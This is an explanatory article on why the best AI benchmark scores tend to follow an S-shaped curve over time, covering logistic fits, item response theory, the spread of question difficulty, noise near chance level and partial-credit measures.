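# The S-shaped curve in AI benchmark progress: how scores on a single test rise over time

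## Reading the score history of a benchmark

The S-shaped curve in AI benchmark progress shows how the best score that AI models reach on a single test changes over time. The score stays low at first, climbs quickly, and then levels off near the top of the scale. People who follow AI use this pattern to judge how useful a test still is and to guess when models will master it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, while FrontierMath has a few hundred very hard mathematics problems. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that evaluators use this score to estimate both how well a model does on these particular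 items and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A history of scores on one benchmark directly measures only the first. Because the items stay the same, a change in the score has to come from the models or from how evaluators tested them.

### From dated scores to a frontier curve

The score history of a benchmark is the list of dated scores that AI models have reached on it. Most of these scores are not records, because small, cheap models keep appearing alongside large ones, so a plot of every score looks like a cloud. Analysts reduce the cloud to a single line, called the frontier curve, by plotting the best score reached by any model up to each date. This curve can rise or stay flat, but it can never fall. For example, if five models score 30%, 42%, 38%, 61% and 55% in order of release, the values of the frontier curve are 30%, 42%, 42%, 61% and 61%.

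*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) plots every result as a dot and draws a line through the record scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the same running maximum the "frontier envelope".

Keeping only the highest score to date discards a lot of data. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and the five benchmarks with fitted growth curves had between seven and ten frontier points each. Many benchmarks have fewer. Of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, only about half had results from three or more dates. Errors that inflate a score can also distort the curve. If a model scores too high because its training data contained the answers, that score stays in the frontier curve until another model beats it.

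### The three phases

The S-curve claim is that the yearly gain in the best score grows at first, then shrinks, and does not grow again. The research group Epoch AI explains these phases by the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

In the slow start, even the best models are far too weak for the test and score at or near the floor, which is the score of a model with none of the tested skill. The floor is usually zero on a test where the model must write out an answer, and about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing alone earns that much. Models can improve a lot in this phase while their scores barely change.

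In the rapid rise, capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Some items are within reach and others are not yet, so each improvement in the models brings in new correct answers. (How widely the items differ in difficulty decides how gradual this is.)

Scores plateau when models are capable enough to answer nearly every item. They are then close to the ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get. This ceiling can be below 100% because, as Ott and colleagues note, some items in a test set may be mislabelled. They also warn against reading every flat stretch as a ceiling. A frontier curve also goes flat when the underlying technology stops improving or when researchers lose interest and stop submitting results, and the curve looks the same in each case.

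### The logistic curve

The usual way to write the S down is the four-parameter logistic curve:

s(t) = c + (L − c) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the best score at date t. The floor c is the level the curve starts from, and the ceiling L is the level it approaches. The midpoint t0 is the date when the score is halfway between c and L and rising fastest. The rate k sets how fast the score rises, which at the midpoint is k(L − c)/4 per year. Changing t0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later, and changing k compresses or stretches it around the midpoint.

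On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and a rate of 2 per year, the best score two years before the midpoint is 26%, barely better than guessing. A year later it is 33%. At the midpoint it is 60% and rising at 35 points a year. It reaches 87% one year after the midpoint and 94% after two. The curve is symmetric, so the score takes as long to approach the ceiling as it took to leave the floor. The formula assumes this symmetry, and real score histories may not show it.

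Krakauer fitted the logistic curve to frontier scores and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A straight line fit better for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU, the logistic fit only slightly better than the straight line, but a wide margin was very unlikely with only seven data points.

The logistic curve is easier to work with after a change of scale. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1, 88% a logit of 2 and 95% a logit of about 3. Below one half the values are negative, so 27% corresponds to −1 and 12% to −2. In the simplest case, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the formula above turns into

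logit s(t) = k(t − t0)

which is a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint. With any other floor and ceiling, the same line appears once the score has been re-expressed as a share of the distance between them, p = (s − c)/(L − c).

The straight line makes two properties of the S-curve easy to see. First, moving from 50% to 73% takes the same time as moving from 88% to 95%, though the first gain is three times as large in percentage points. Second, the curve is close to exponential far from the midpoint. Early on, the score's distance above the floor grows by roughly the same factor every year, and later the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by that factor. Someone who sees only the first few scores could therefore mistake a logistic curve for exponential growth.

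### From time to capability, and from capability to score

Benchmark scores rise over time because developers release more capable models, and more capable models answer more items correctly. Every frontier curve combines these two steps, and the S-shape can come entirely from the second, the relationship between capability and score.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the second step as

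score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function running from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, an unobserved quantity that they assume to lie on a single scale. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope α says how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

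The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method. Epoch AI scales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single ECI value can correspond to very different scores on different tests. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's data, and it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but 19% on FrontierMath.

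The simplest assumption for the first step is that the capability of the best models grows by a constant amount g each year from a starting value C0. Putting that into the equation gives a logistic curve in time, with rate k = αg and midpoint t0 = (D − C0)/g. Steady growth in capability can therefore produce an S-shaped score history. The invented figures below show this for two tests that differ only in difficulty. Both have a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 0.15 per capability point.

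| Year | Capability of best model | Test A (difficulty 120) | Gain in points | Test B (difficulty 150) | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 110 | 18% | | 0% | |
| 1 | 120 | 50% | 32 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 130 | 82% | 32 | 5% | 4 |
| 3 | 140 | 95% | 13 | 18% | 13 |
| 4 | 150 | 99% | 4 | 50% | 32 |
| 5 | 160 | 100% | 1 | 82% | 32 |

Capability rises by 10 points every year, but between year 3 and year 4 the yearly gain falls from 13 points to 4 on test A and rises from 13 to 32 on test B. Someone who watches only one of the tests would therefore think progress was slowing down or speeding up, depending on the test. The scores can also hide a real change of pace. If capability had grown by only 5 points in year 4, test B would still have gained 14 points, slightly more than the year before.

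Because k = αg, the score history of a single benchmark reveals only the product of the benchmark's slope (α) and the yearly growth in capability (g). A rate of 1.5 per year could mean that capability grows by 10 points a year on a test with slope 0.15, or by 5 points a year on a test with slope 0.3. Separating the two requires the same models' results on several benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues used. Their statistical model does not include dates. When they later plotted the estimated capability of the best models against release date, it rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, scores would rise by at most 14 percentage points a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by at most 55 on one with a slope of 4.

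That straight line is good evidence that scores can follow an S-curve even when models improve at a steady rate, but it depends on two simplifications. The method uses the same logistic shape for every benchmark, and a different shape would stretch some parts of the capability scale and squeeze others. It also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The score history of one benchmark therefore partly reflects which skills developers were working on at the time.

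### Other curves with the same shape

Researchers also report S-curves with something other than the date on the horizontal axis, and readers can easily misapply a conclusion from one kind of plot to another.

One common choice is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the logit of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to the logarithm of its training compute, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for developer and release period, they found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logit, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Most of the models were far from the frontier when they were released, so this result describes how scores vary with compute rather than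 over time. Still, it helps explain why capability rose over the period. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which at 0.79 per factor of ten adds 2.9 to the logit, enough to raise a score from 19% to 81%.

Scores can also be plotted against the compute used during a single training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward, and tracked its success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training. A logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time, closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling was a limit of the training method rather than of the test, since using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from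 52% to 61% on the same problems.

The third kind of plot shows score against the time that an agent, an AI system working through many steps by itself, spends on one task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a team at ByteDance gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, and recorded the best score so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the results closely followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of elapsed time (R² of at least 0.997 for every model). Individual tasks did not follow this curve. Some showed long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and reports that the gains from extra tokens differ sharply between benchmarks.

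The compute and task-time plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from six to twelve. The frontier curve has a linear axis of calendar dates. It tracks different models over time, each with a single score that depends on how long the evaluator let the model work. A longer time limit can therefore raise the frontier curve without a new model.

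## How the spread of question difficulty produces an S-shaped curve

The main reason to expect an S-shaped link between capability and score is that the questions in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If most are of medium difficulty, improving models will learn to answer a few easy questions first, then many medium ones, and finally a few hard ones.

### When a model either can or cannot solve an item

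Suppose that every item has a difficulty b, on the same scale as capability, and that a model solves the item whenever its capability C is above b. The model then solves exactly the items with difficulties below C, and its score is their share of the test:

score(C) = share of items with b < C = F(C)

F is the cumulative distribution of difficulty. Drawing the score curve means ordering the items from easiest to hardest and counting how many the model has passed.

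The steepness of the curve at any point depends on how many items have difficulties near the model's ability at that point. If 4% of the items have difficulties between 149 and 150, a model whose ability rises from 149 to 150 gains 4 percentage points. The curve is therefore S-shaped when few items are easy, many are of medium difficulty and few are hard.

For example, suppose the difficulties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of the items lie between 140 and 160. A model with capability C then scores Φ((C − 150)/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best model's capability rises by 15 points a year, from 120 to 180 over four years, its successive scores are about 0.1%, 7%, 50%, 93% and 99.9%. The yearly gains are therefore about 7, 43, 43 and 7 percentage points.

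### When a model solves an item only some of the time

Real models are less tidy than this. A model that sees the same question ten times may answer it correctly on six of them. Test theorists therefore give each item its own response curve, which shows how the probability of a correct answer rises with capability. One common choice is

P(correct) = Φ((C − b)/s)

A model whose capability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The width s sets how gradually the success rate rises with capability, and a model s points above the difficulty succeeds 84% of the time. As s shrinks towards zero, the item becomes all-or-nothing again.

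The benchmark score is now the average of all these item curves. When the difficulties are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average has a simple form. An item with a gradual response behaves like an all-or-nothing item whose threshold shifts a little on every attempt. The model succeeds if b + e is below C, where e is a random normal shift with standard deviation s. Across the whole benchmark, b + e is a sum of two independent normal quantities, so it is normal too, and its variance is the sum of theirs. This gives

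score(C) = Φ((C − μ)/√(σ² + s²))

The curve keeps its midpoint and its S-shape but becomes wider. In the example above, giving every item a width of 10 raises the total width from 10 to 14.1, and the three yearly scores change from 7%, 50% and 93% to 14%, 50% and 86%.

An S-shaped score history alone cannot show how much of the curve's width comes from the spread of difficulty. According to the formula, if all the items were equally difficult (σ = 0), the score would still follow an S, with the same width s as the curve for a single item. A test with σ = 14 and s = 2 also has exactly the same score curve as one with σ = 10 and s = 10, because σ² + s² = 200 for both. Separating the two sources of width requires results on individual items.

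### Spreads that give other curves

Question difficulties may not form a bell curve. The table below compares four invented tests with all-or-nothing questions. Each row is one year later than the row above it, and capability grows by 15 points a year.

- The bell-curve test is the one from the example.
- The evenly spread test has the same number of items at every difficulty from 120 to 180.
- The two-cluster test has half its items around 130 and half around 175, each with a standard deviation of 5.
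- The hard-tail test has 70% of its items in a bell curve around 140, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 30% spread evenly from 150 to 225.

| Capability of best model | Bell curve | Evenly spread | Two clusters | Long hard tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 135 | 7% | 25% | 42% | 22% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 165 | 93% | 75% | 51% | 76% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
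| 195 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 210 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

On the test with evenly spread difficulty, the score rises in a straight line until the model answers every question correctly. If the chance of answering each question correctly rose gradually rather than all at once, the corners at the start and end of the rise would be rounded, but the long middle would stay straight.

On the two-cluster test, the score rises twice. Between the two rises it gains only one point in a year, because the test has hardly any questions of intermediate difficulty. An observer could easily mistake 50% for a ceiling, although the models are improving as fast as ever.

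On the hard-tail test, the score rises from 2% to 76% in three years, then takes another three to reach 94%. A frontier curve with such a slow finish is hard to interpret, because a slowdown in the models themselves would produce the same scores on a bell-curve test. Distinguishing between these explanations requires independent knowledge of how difficult the remaining questions are.

Some real benchmarks have both clusters and a tail. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests AI agents on the files of a personal computer, gives each of its 581 questions a difficulty score. The largest group, 115 questions about retrieving facts, has a difficulty of about 47. A smaller group of 26 questions, which require the agent to build a profile of the computer's user, has a difficulty near 97, and more than a quarter of all questions are rated 70 or above. The nine methods tested did worse as difficulty rose.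 The difficulty score is not a capability scale, so it cannot predict when each rise in results will come, but this spread would naturally produce a quick gain followed by a slow finish.

The distribution of difficulty also shapes how one model's score rises with repeated attempts at each problem, the subject of *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average success rate across a benchmark improves much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that this power law arises only if enough problems have success probabilities very close to zero. As on the hard-tail test, the average curve has a different shape from the curve of any single item.

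### The same result in human testing

Psychologists worked out this relationship long before anyone tested language models. Lord (1952) began *A Theory of Test Scores* with the problem that a raw score depends heavily on which items are in the test. The same group's scores can be skewed in one direction on one test and in the opposite direction on another, even though both tests measure the same ability.

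Lord gave each item a normal response curve like the one above and pointed out that the expected score at any level of ability is the sum of the item curves at that level. Every item curve is almost flat at very low and very high ability and rises somewhere in between. The sum must therefore bend, and Lord called the relation between score and ability "necessarily curvilinear". The bend is strongest when the items are equally difficult and closely related. Lord also cautioned that people whose abilities fall within a narrow range may all lie on a nearly straight part of the curve. For the same reason, an AI benchmark's score history that covers only 30% to 70% will look like a straight line.

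The logistic version came later. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, replaced the normal curve with

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.7a(C − b)))

where b is again the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The factor 1.7 makes the two curves nearly coincide, and with it they never differ by more than one percentage point. The logistic curve is easier to handle mathematically. All-or-nothing items are the limiting case in which a becomes infinite, and a further parameter can raise the bottom of the curve to allow for guessing.

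Models of this kind belong to item response theory, which uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate test-takers' ability and the items' properties together. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Birnbaum doubted that real items are so uniform, citing five tests taken by 3,805 people. The correlation between success on an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even after excluding the most and least discriminating 5% of items.

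Researchers now apply the same method to language models by treating each model as a test-taker. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimates the properties of questions in 11 benchmarks. A question about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun has a difficulty of −2.2, and a task to write a function that counts matching pairs of numbers has a difficulty of 1.7. Discrimination also varies, and is high for a quantitative reasoning problem and low for a common-sense inference task.

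### From items to whole benchmarks

Item response theory needs to know which items each model got right, and for many benchmarks the only published result is the overall score. Ho and colleagues therefore apply the logistic curve to the benchmark as a whole, which gives the equation from the previous section:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, not the standard deviation used above. They get the S-shape from a different assumption, that a score rises roughly in line with capability except where a test is far too easy or far too hard. They use the logistic curve to smooth the transitions.

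They describe the slope α as controlling the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks. The derivation from individual items makes this more precise. By Birnbaum's approximation, a normal score curve of total width √(σ² + s²), with σ once more the spread of difficulty, is nearly the same as a logistic curve with slope

α ≈ 1.7/√(σ² + s²)

The bell-curve test with all-or-nothing items has a slope of 0.17 per capability point. Giving its items a width of 10 lowers the slope to 0.12. A benchmark can therefore have a low slope because its tasks vary widely in difficulty, or because models become reliable on each task only gradually.

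### What is known about real difficulty distributions

The most familiar evidence is how long tasks take people. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix. According to Epoch AI, about 90% of the tasks would take less than an hour, so few remain once models can do an hour's work. The task lengths look roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. If the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and the score should follow an S-shaped cumulative normal curve over time.

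*EdgeBench* notes that a lognormal distribution arises when difficulty is the product of many independent factors, which is a plausible explanation for the pattern. For example, unfamiliar code may double the time a repair takes, and a fault that is hard to reproduce may then triple that. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Still, task length is only a stand-in for difficulty, because a short task can require very rare knowledge.

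The task suite of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, is closer to the straight-line case because its task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 new shorter ones and timed skilled people on them. They also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Each doubling of the time horizon has come with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the overall score.

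The spread of difficulty is only roughly even. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks with estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range that the best models were crossing in 2025. With so few tasks in that range, luck on a handful of them can noticeably change a model's apparent progress.

Human working time measures difficulty indirectly, and two studies from 2026 instead estimated difficulty from language models' answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts per item, and fitted a Rasch-type model. For benchmarks that test agents, they used published results. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to a range of 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average,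 the items would have to move to be evenly spread.

This distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It ranged from 0.04 for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 agent tasks, to 0.18 for ScienceQA, which has more than 4,000 science questions. A bell curve that fills the scale out to three standard deviations on each side would have a distance of about 0.12. The larger values are what one would expect if difficulties often bunch together, but they do not prove it, because a lopsided distribution can have the same distance as a symmetrical one.

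Sun and colleagues also found large gaps. In the 2024 and 2025 sets from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the five widest gaps between neighbouring items take up about half of the difficulty range. Each set has only 30 problems, so the score curve rises in steps of 3.3 points. The small number of problems does not fully explain the gaps, because HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, has a single gap covering 16.5% of its difficulty range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on problems whose difficulty lies inside such a gap, repeated runs cannot reliably reveal the improvement, however many there are. In practice, some of it would probably show, because a model that improves at one level of difficulty usually improves a little at neighbouring levels too.

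If a score curve is the average of item curves, a model's capability and the properties of the items should be enough to reconstruct it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, tested this on 6,612 snapshots of small language models, saved at different stages of training, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks. Estimated capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers split each benchmark into an easier and a harder part, estimated each snapshot's capability from the easier part alone, and combined that estimate with the known properties of the harder items to predict scores on the harder part. The predicted curves generally stayed close to the actual ones. Capability measured on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge.

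This is stronger support than a good fit to a single score history, because the harder items were not used to estimate the models' capability. However, the models had at most one billion parameters, so they were far from the frontier. The method also found no predictable trend on three of the ten benchmarks. On one of them, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of difficulty was only 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. Under the formula for the width of the score curve, such a small spread would produce a very steep rise only if the items also responded sharply to capability. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to items that are too similar and carry too little information about the models.

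### Narrow tests and wide tests

In choosing how widely to spread question difficulty, a benchmark's designer trades sensitivity against how long the test stays useful. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question reveals most about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A much weaker model will almost certainly fail it, and a much stronger one will almost certainly pass. A thousand questions of similar difficulty therefore make a very sensitive test over a narrow range of capability. Spreading the same thousand over a wider range keeps the test useful for longer but leaves fewer questions near any particular model's ability.

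Suppose two tests each have 1,000 randomly chosen items and the same midpoint, but one has a total width of 10 capability points and the other has a width of 20. For a model at the midpoint, the random choice of items gives the score a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on either test. The narrow test's score rises by 4 percentage points for each capability point, so this error corresponds to 0.4 capability points. The wide test's score rises half as fast, so the error is 0.8 capability points. For a model 30 capability points above the midpoint, the wide test is more precise. The model scores 99.9% on the narrow test, where the score barely changes with capability, and the error grows to 2.6 capability points. On the wide test, it scores 93% and the error is 1.2 capability points.

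Real benchmarks also lose much of their precision near the top. One can estimate the uncertainty in a model's ability at a given score by dividing the typical scatter of actual scores around the benchmark's fitted curve by the curve's slope at that score. With Epoch AI's public data, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the slope of a logistic curve at a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about five times smaller at 95% than at 50%. The 4-point figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes equal scatter at every score, whereas real scores scatter less near the ends of the scale.

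A score that varies little between runs can still be a poor measure of capability. Lord observed that a test's scores have the smallest measurement error for the people it is worst at telling apart, since they are almost sure to get everything right or everything wrong. Similarly, a model that scores 99% on every run could have a capability anywhere in a wide range.

### The objection that benchmarks need not share a shape

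If the spread of item difficulty determines the curve's shape, benchmarks with different spreads should have differently shaped curves, and a test with items clustered at two levels of difficulty will not follow a logistic curve of any slope. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption in Ho and colleagues' equation that one logistic shape suits every benchmark.

The capability scale depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If newer benchmarks have curves of a different shape, the method could make steady progress look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration. Without an assumption about shape, the scores are enough to rank models but not to measure how far apart their capabilities are.

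The test theorist Birnbaum noted that the choice of curve for a single item is partly a convention, because we can stretch or squeeze the ability scale until the curve has the desired form. Once the scale is fixed, the shape of a second item's curve is a matter of fact. Lord's definition of ability includes a check based on the same principle. His theory applies only if a single scale makes all the item curves normal at once. The shape of one benchmark's curve against capability is thus partly a choice, but the claim that many benchmarks share a shape can be tested.

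A related objection is that there may be no single scale. In the standard models of item response theory, an AI model with higher overall ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out. The paper uses an alternative that also places AI models and items in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of success. An AI model can then be strong overall and still weak on a particular group of items. Ho and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found two main components, a general one and another that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. When more than one skill is involved, items no longer have a fixed order of difficulty.

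The usual reply is that the simple model works well enough. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The exact curve also seems to matter little, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the logistic. *EdgeBench* similarly reports that several S-shaped curves fit almost equally well for scores that rise with working time, and it uses the logistic because of how the curve can be interpreted, not because of its fit.

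This reply is convincing for the middle of the curve, where the alternatives nearly coincide. If difficulties bunch in the middle, any of these curves will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. But because they fit the data equally well, we cannot yet tell which is right, and they differ near the ends. Three widths above the midpoint, a normal curve leaves 0.13% of items unsolved, while the matching logistic curve leaves 0.6%, more than four times as many.

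## Scores near chance level and the early progress they hide

The bottom of an S-curve is almost flat, so models of very different capability can get nearly the same score there. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Finer measurements can detect some of the improvement the score misses, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much they detect.

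### Two kinds of floor

Because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test and almost nothing on an open-ended one, a score of 40% means less on the first than on the second. To put the two on the same footing, analysts correct for guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share q of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its expected score is

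s = q + (1 − q)c

and solving for q gives

q = (s − c)/(1 − c)

On a four-option test, where random guessing would average 25%, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20% after correcting for chance. On a ten-option test, where guessing would average 10%, the same 40% becomes 33%.

The correction treats every item as either known or a blind guess, but models often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every item, and guesses between the other two, scores about 50%. The formula turns this into 33%, although the model knows none of the answers for certain. A corrected score is therefore safer to read as a distance above chance than as the share of answers the model knows.

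Leaving out the floor can also distort capability estimates. On a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, a score of 25% has a logit of −1.1. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 per capability point, this score would place a model about 7 points below the benchmark's difficulty. A model that only guesses would get this estimate however weak it was.

### How noisy a score at the floor is

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions. If a model guesses on all of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75/198), or about 3 percentage points, so roughly 95% of such scores would fall between 19% and 31%. A model that knows the answers to 5% of the questions and guesses on the rest should score about 29%, which is within that range. Correcting for guessing doesn't make this progress easier to detect, because it multiplies the standard error by the same factor as the score's distance from chance,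 raising the error to about 4 points. A test with more questions has a smaller error. On MMLU, which has about 14,000, the standard error at chance is only 0.4 points.

The frontier curve can turn this noise into apparent progress because it keeps the highest score to date. If 20 models with no relevant skill each take a 198-question test once and guess independently, the best score will be about 31% on average. A frontier curve drawn from the 20 results in order of release would climb by several points and never fall.

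Open-ended tests have the opposite problem, because a weak model can score zero even if it has some ability. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 50 problems scores zero with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Even a model with a chance of nearly 6% per problem would score zero about one time in 20. The date of the first score above zero therefore depends partly on luck.

Scores at the floor are also little help in predicting how far away the rise is. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of their results on them come from the flat part of the curve. In tests of past forecasts, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) likewise found that predictions need to be based on some existing progress.

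### Measures that show progress earlier

Evaluators can detect progress that near-chance scores hide by measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer. Language models compute a probability for every possible next token. If the right option's probability rises from 1% to 10% while a wrong option stays at 50%, the model still gets the question wrong, but it has come closer. Evaluators need access to these probabilities, which many developers of leading models do not provide. The method also requires an answer with one fixed wording, so it is poorly suited to agents that work through a long task in their own way.

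The probability of the right answer can also rise without the model getting any closer to choosing it. A model may learn what answers to a certain kind of question look like, which makes all the options more probable. If the right option goes from 0.1% to 1% and a tempting wrong one from 0.2% to 2%, the right answer is ten times as probable as before, but the wrong one is still twice as probable as the right one.

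Another continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it spreads its confidence evenly over the four options, the score halves to 0.75, even though the model has only become less overconfident.

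Where probabilities are unavailable, evaluators can run the model many times. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Running a whole 50-problem test 20 times gives 1,000 attempts and about ten expected successes, which is enough to distinguish such a model from one with no skill. This requires a budget for the extra runs and a way to mark answers automatically. The answers must also be hard to guess, since ten blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right one 94% of the time. Even on open-ended problems, one success in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. Using the average success rate per attempt avoids both problems.

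A third approach is to give partial credit for the steps a model completes. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that gather and present information, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps. Under the usual success rate, an agent gets credit for a task only if it gets every step right. The paper calls this too coarse for such hard tasks and adds three looser measures. If a task has one checkpoint with two steps and another with eight, and an agent misses only one step, in the first checkpoint, the results would be as follows:

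| Measure | Score on this task |
| --- | --- |
| Complete success | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints fully completed | 50% |
| Average share of each checkpoint completed | 75% |
| Share of all steps completed | 90% |

Giving partial credit therefore requires deciding which steps count as progress. Some steps, such as opening the right web page, may be trivial, and others are worthless unless an earlier step succeeded. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) accounts for these dependencies by counting a step as failed if any step it depends on failed.

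When another AI model grades the work, the grades are sensitive to how the labels are defined and to the grader's biases, according to earlier findings cited in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026). The paper's own checklist ties each item to a quotation from the task and lets the grader abstain when the record of the agent's work does not contain enough evidence.

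Some tasks naturally produce a number, such as a speedup or a contest score, and can be scored without a checklist. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks and concluded that most agent benchmarks discard this information by reducing each run to pass or fail. This loses detail at the top of the scale as well as at the bottom.

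### Nearly solved tasks on ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of partial credit rising while almost no tasks are fully solved. AI agents receive a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must rebuild the program from scratch. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, check whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original.

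None of the nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, nearly solving 3.0% of the tasks, meaning it passed at least 95% of the tests on each. Six of the models nearly solved none. On 11 May 2026, five days after the date on the paper, the leaderboard on ProgramBench's *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026) had GPT 5.5 in first place, with 13.5% of tasks nearly solved and 0.5% fully solved. The best count of nearly solved tasks had risen from 6 to 27, and the best count of full solves from none to one.

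Some of that rise may come from effort rather than capability. GPT 5.5 ran at a setting labelled "xhigh", while the models in the paper used their developers' default settings. Under those defaults, GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475.

A program that passes 95% of its tests may also be further from finished than it sounds. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably track how much of the program works. They recommend using this share only to compare models. The share is good evidence that GPT 5.5 did better than Opus 4.7, but it is a weak guide to how soon models will solve most of the tasks.

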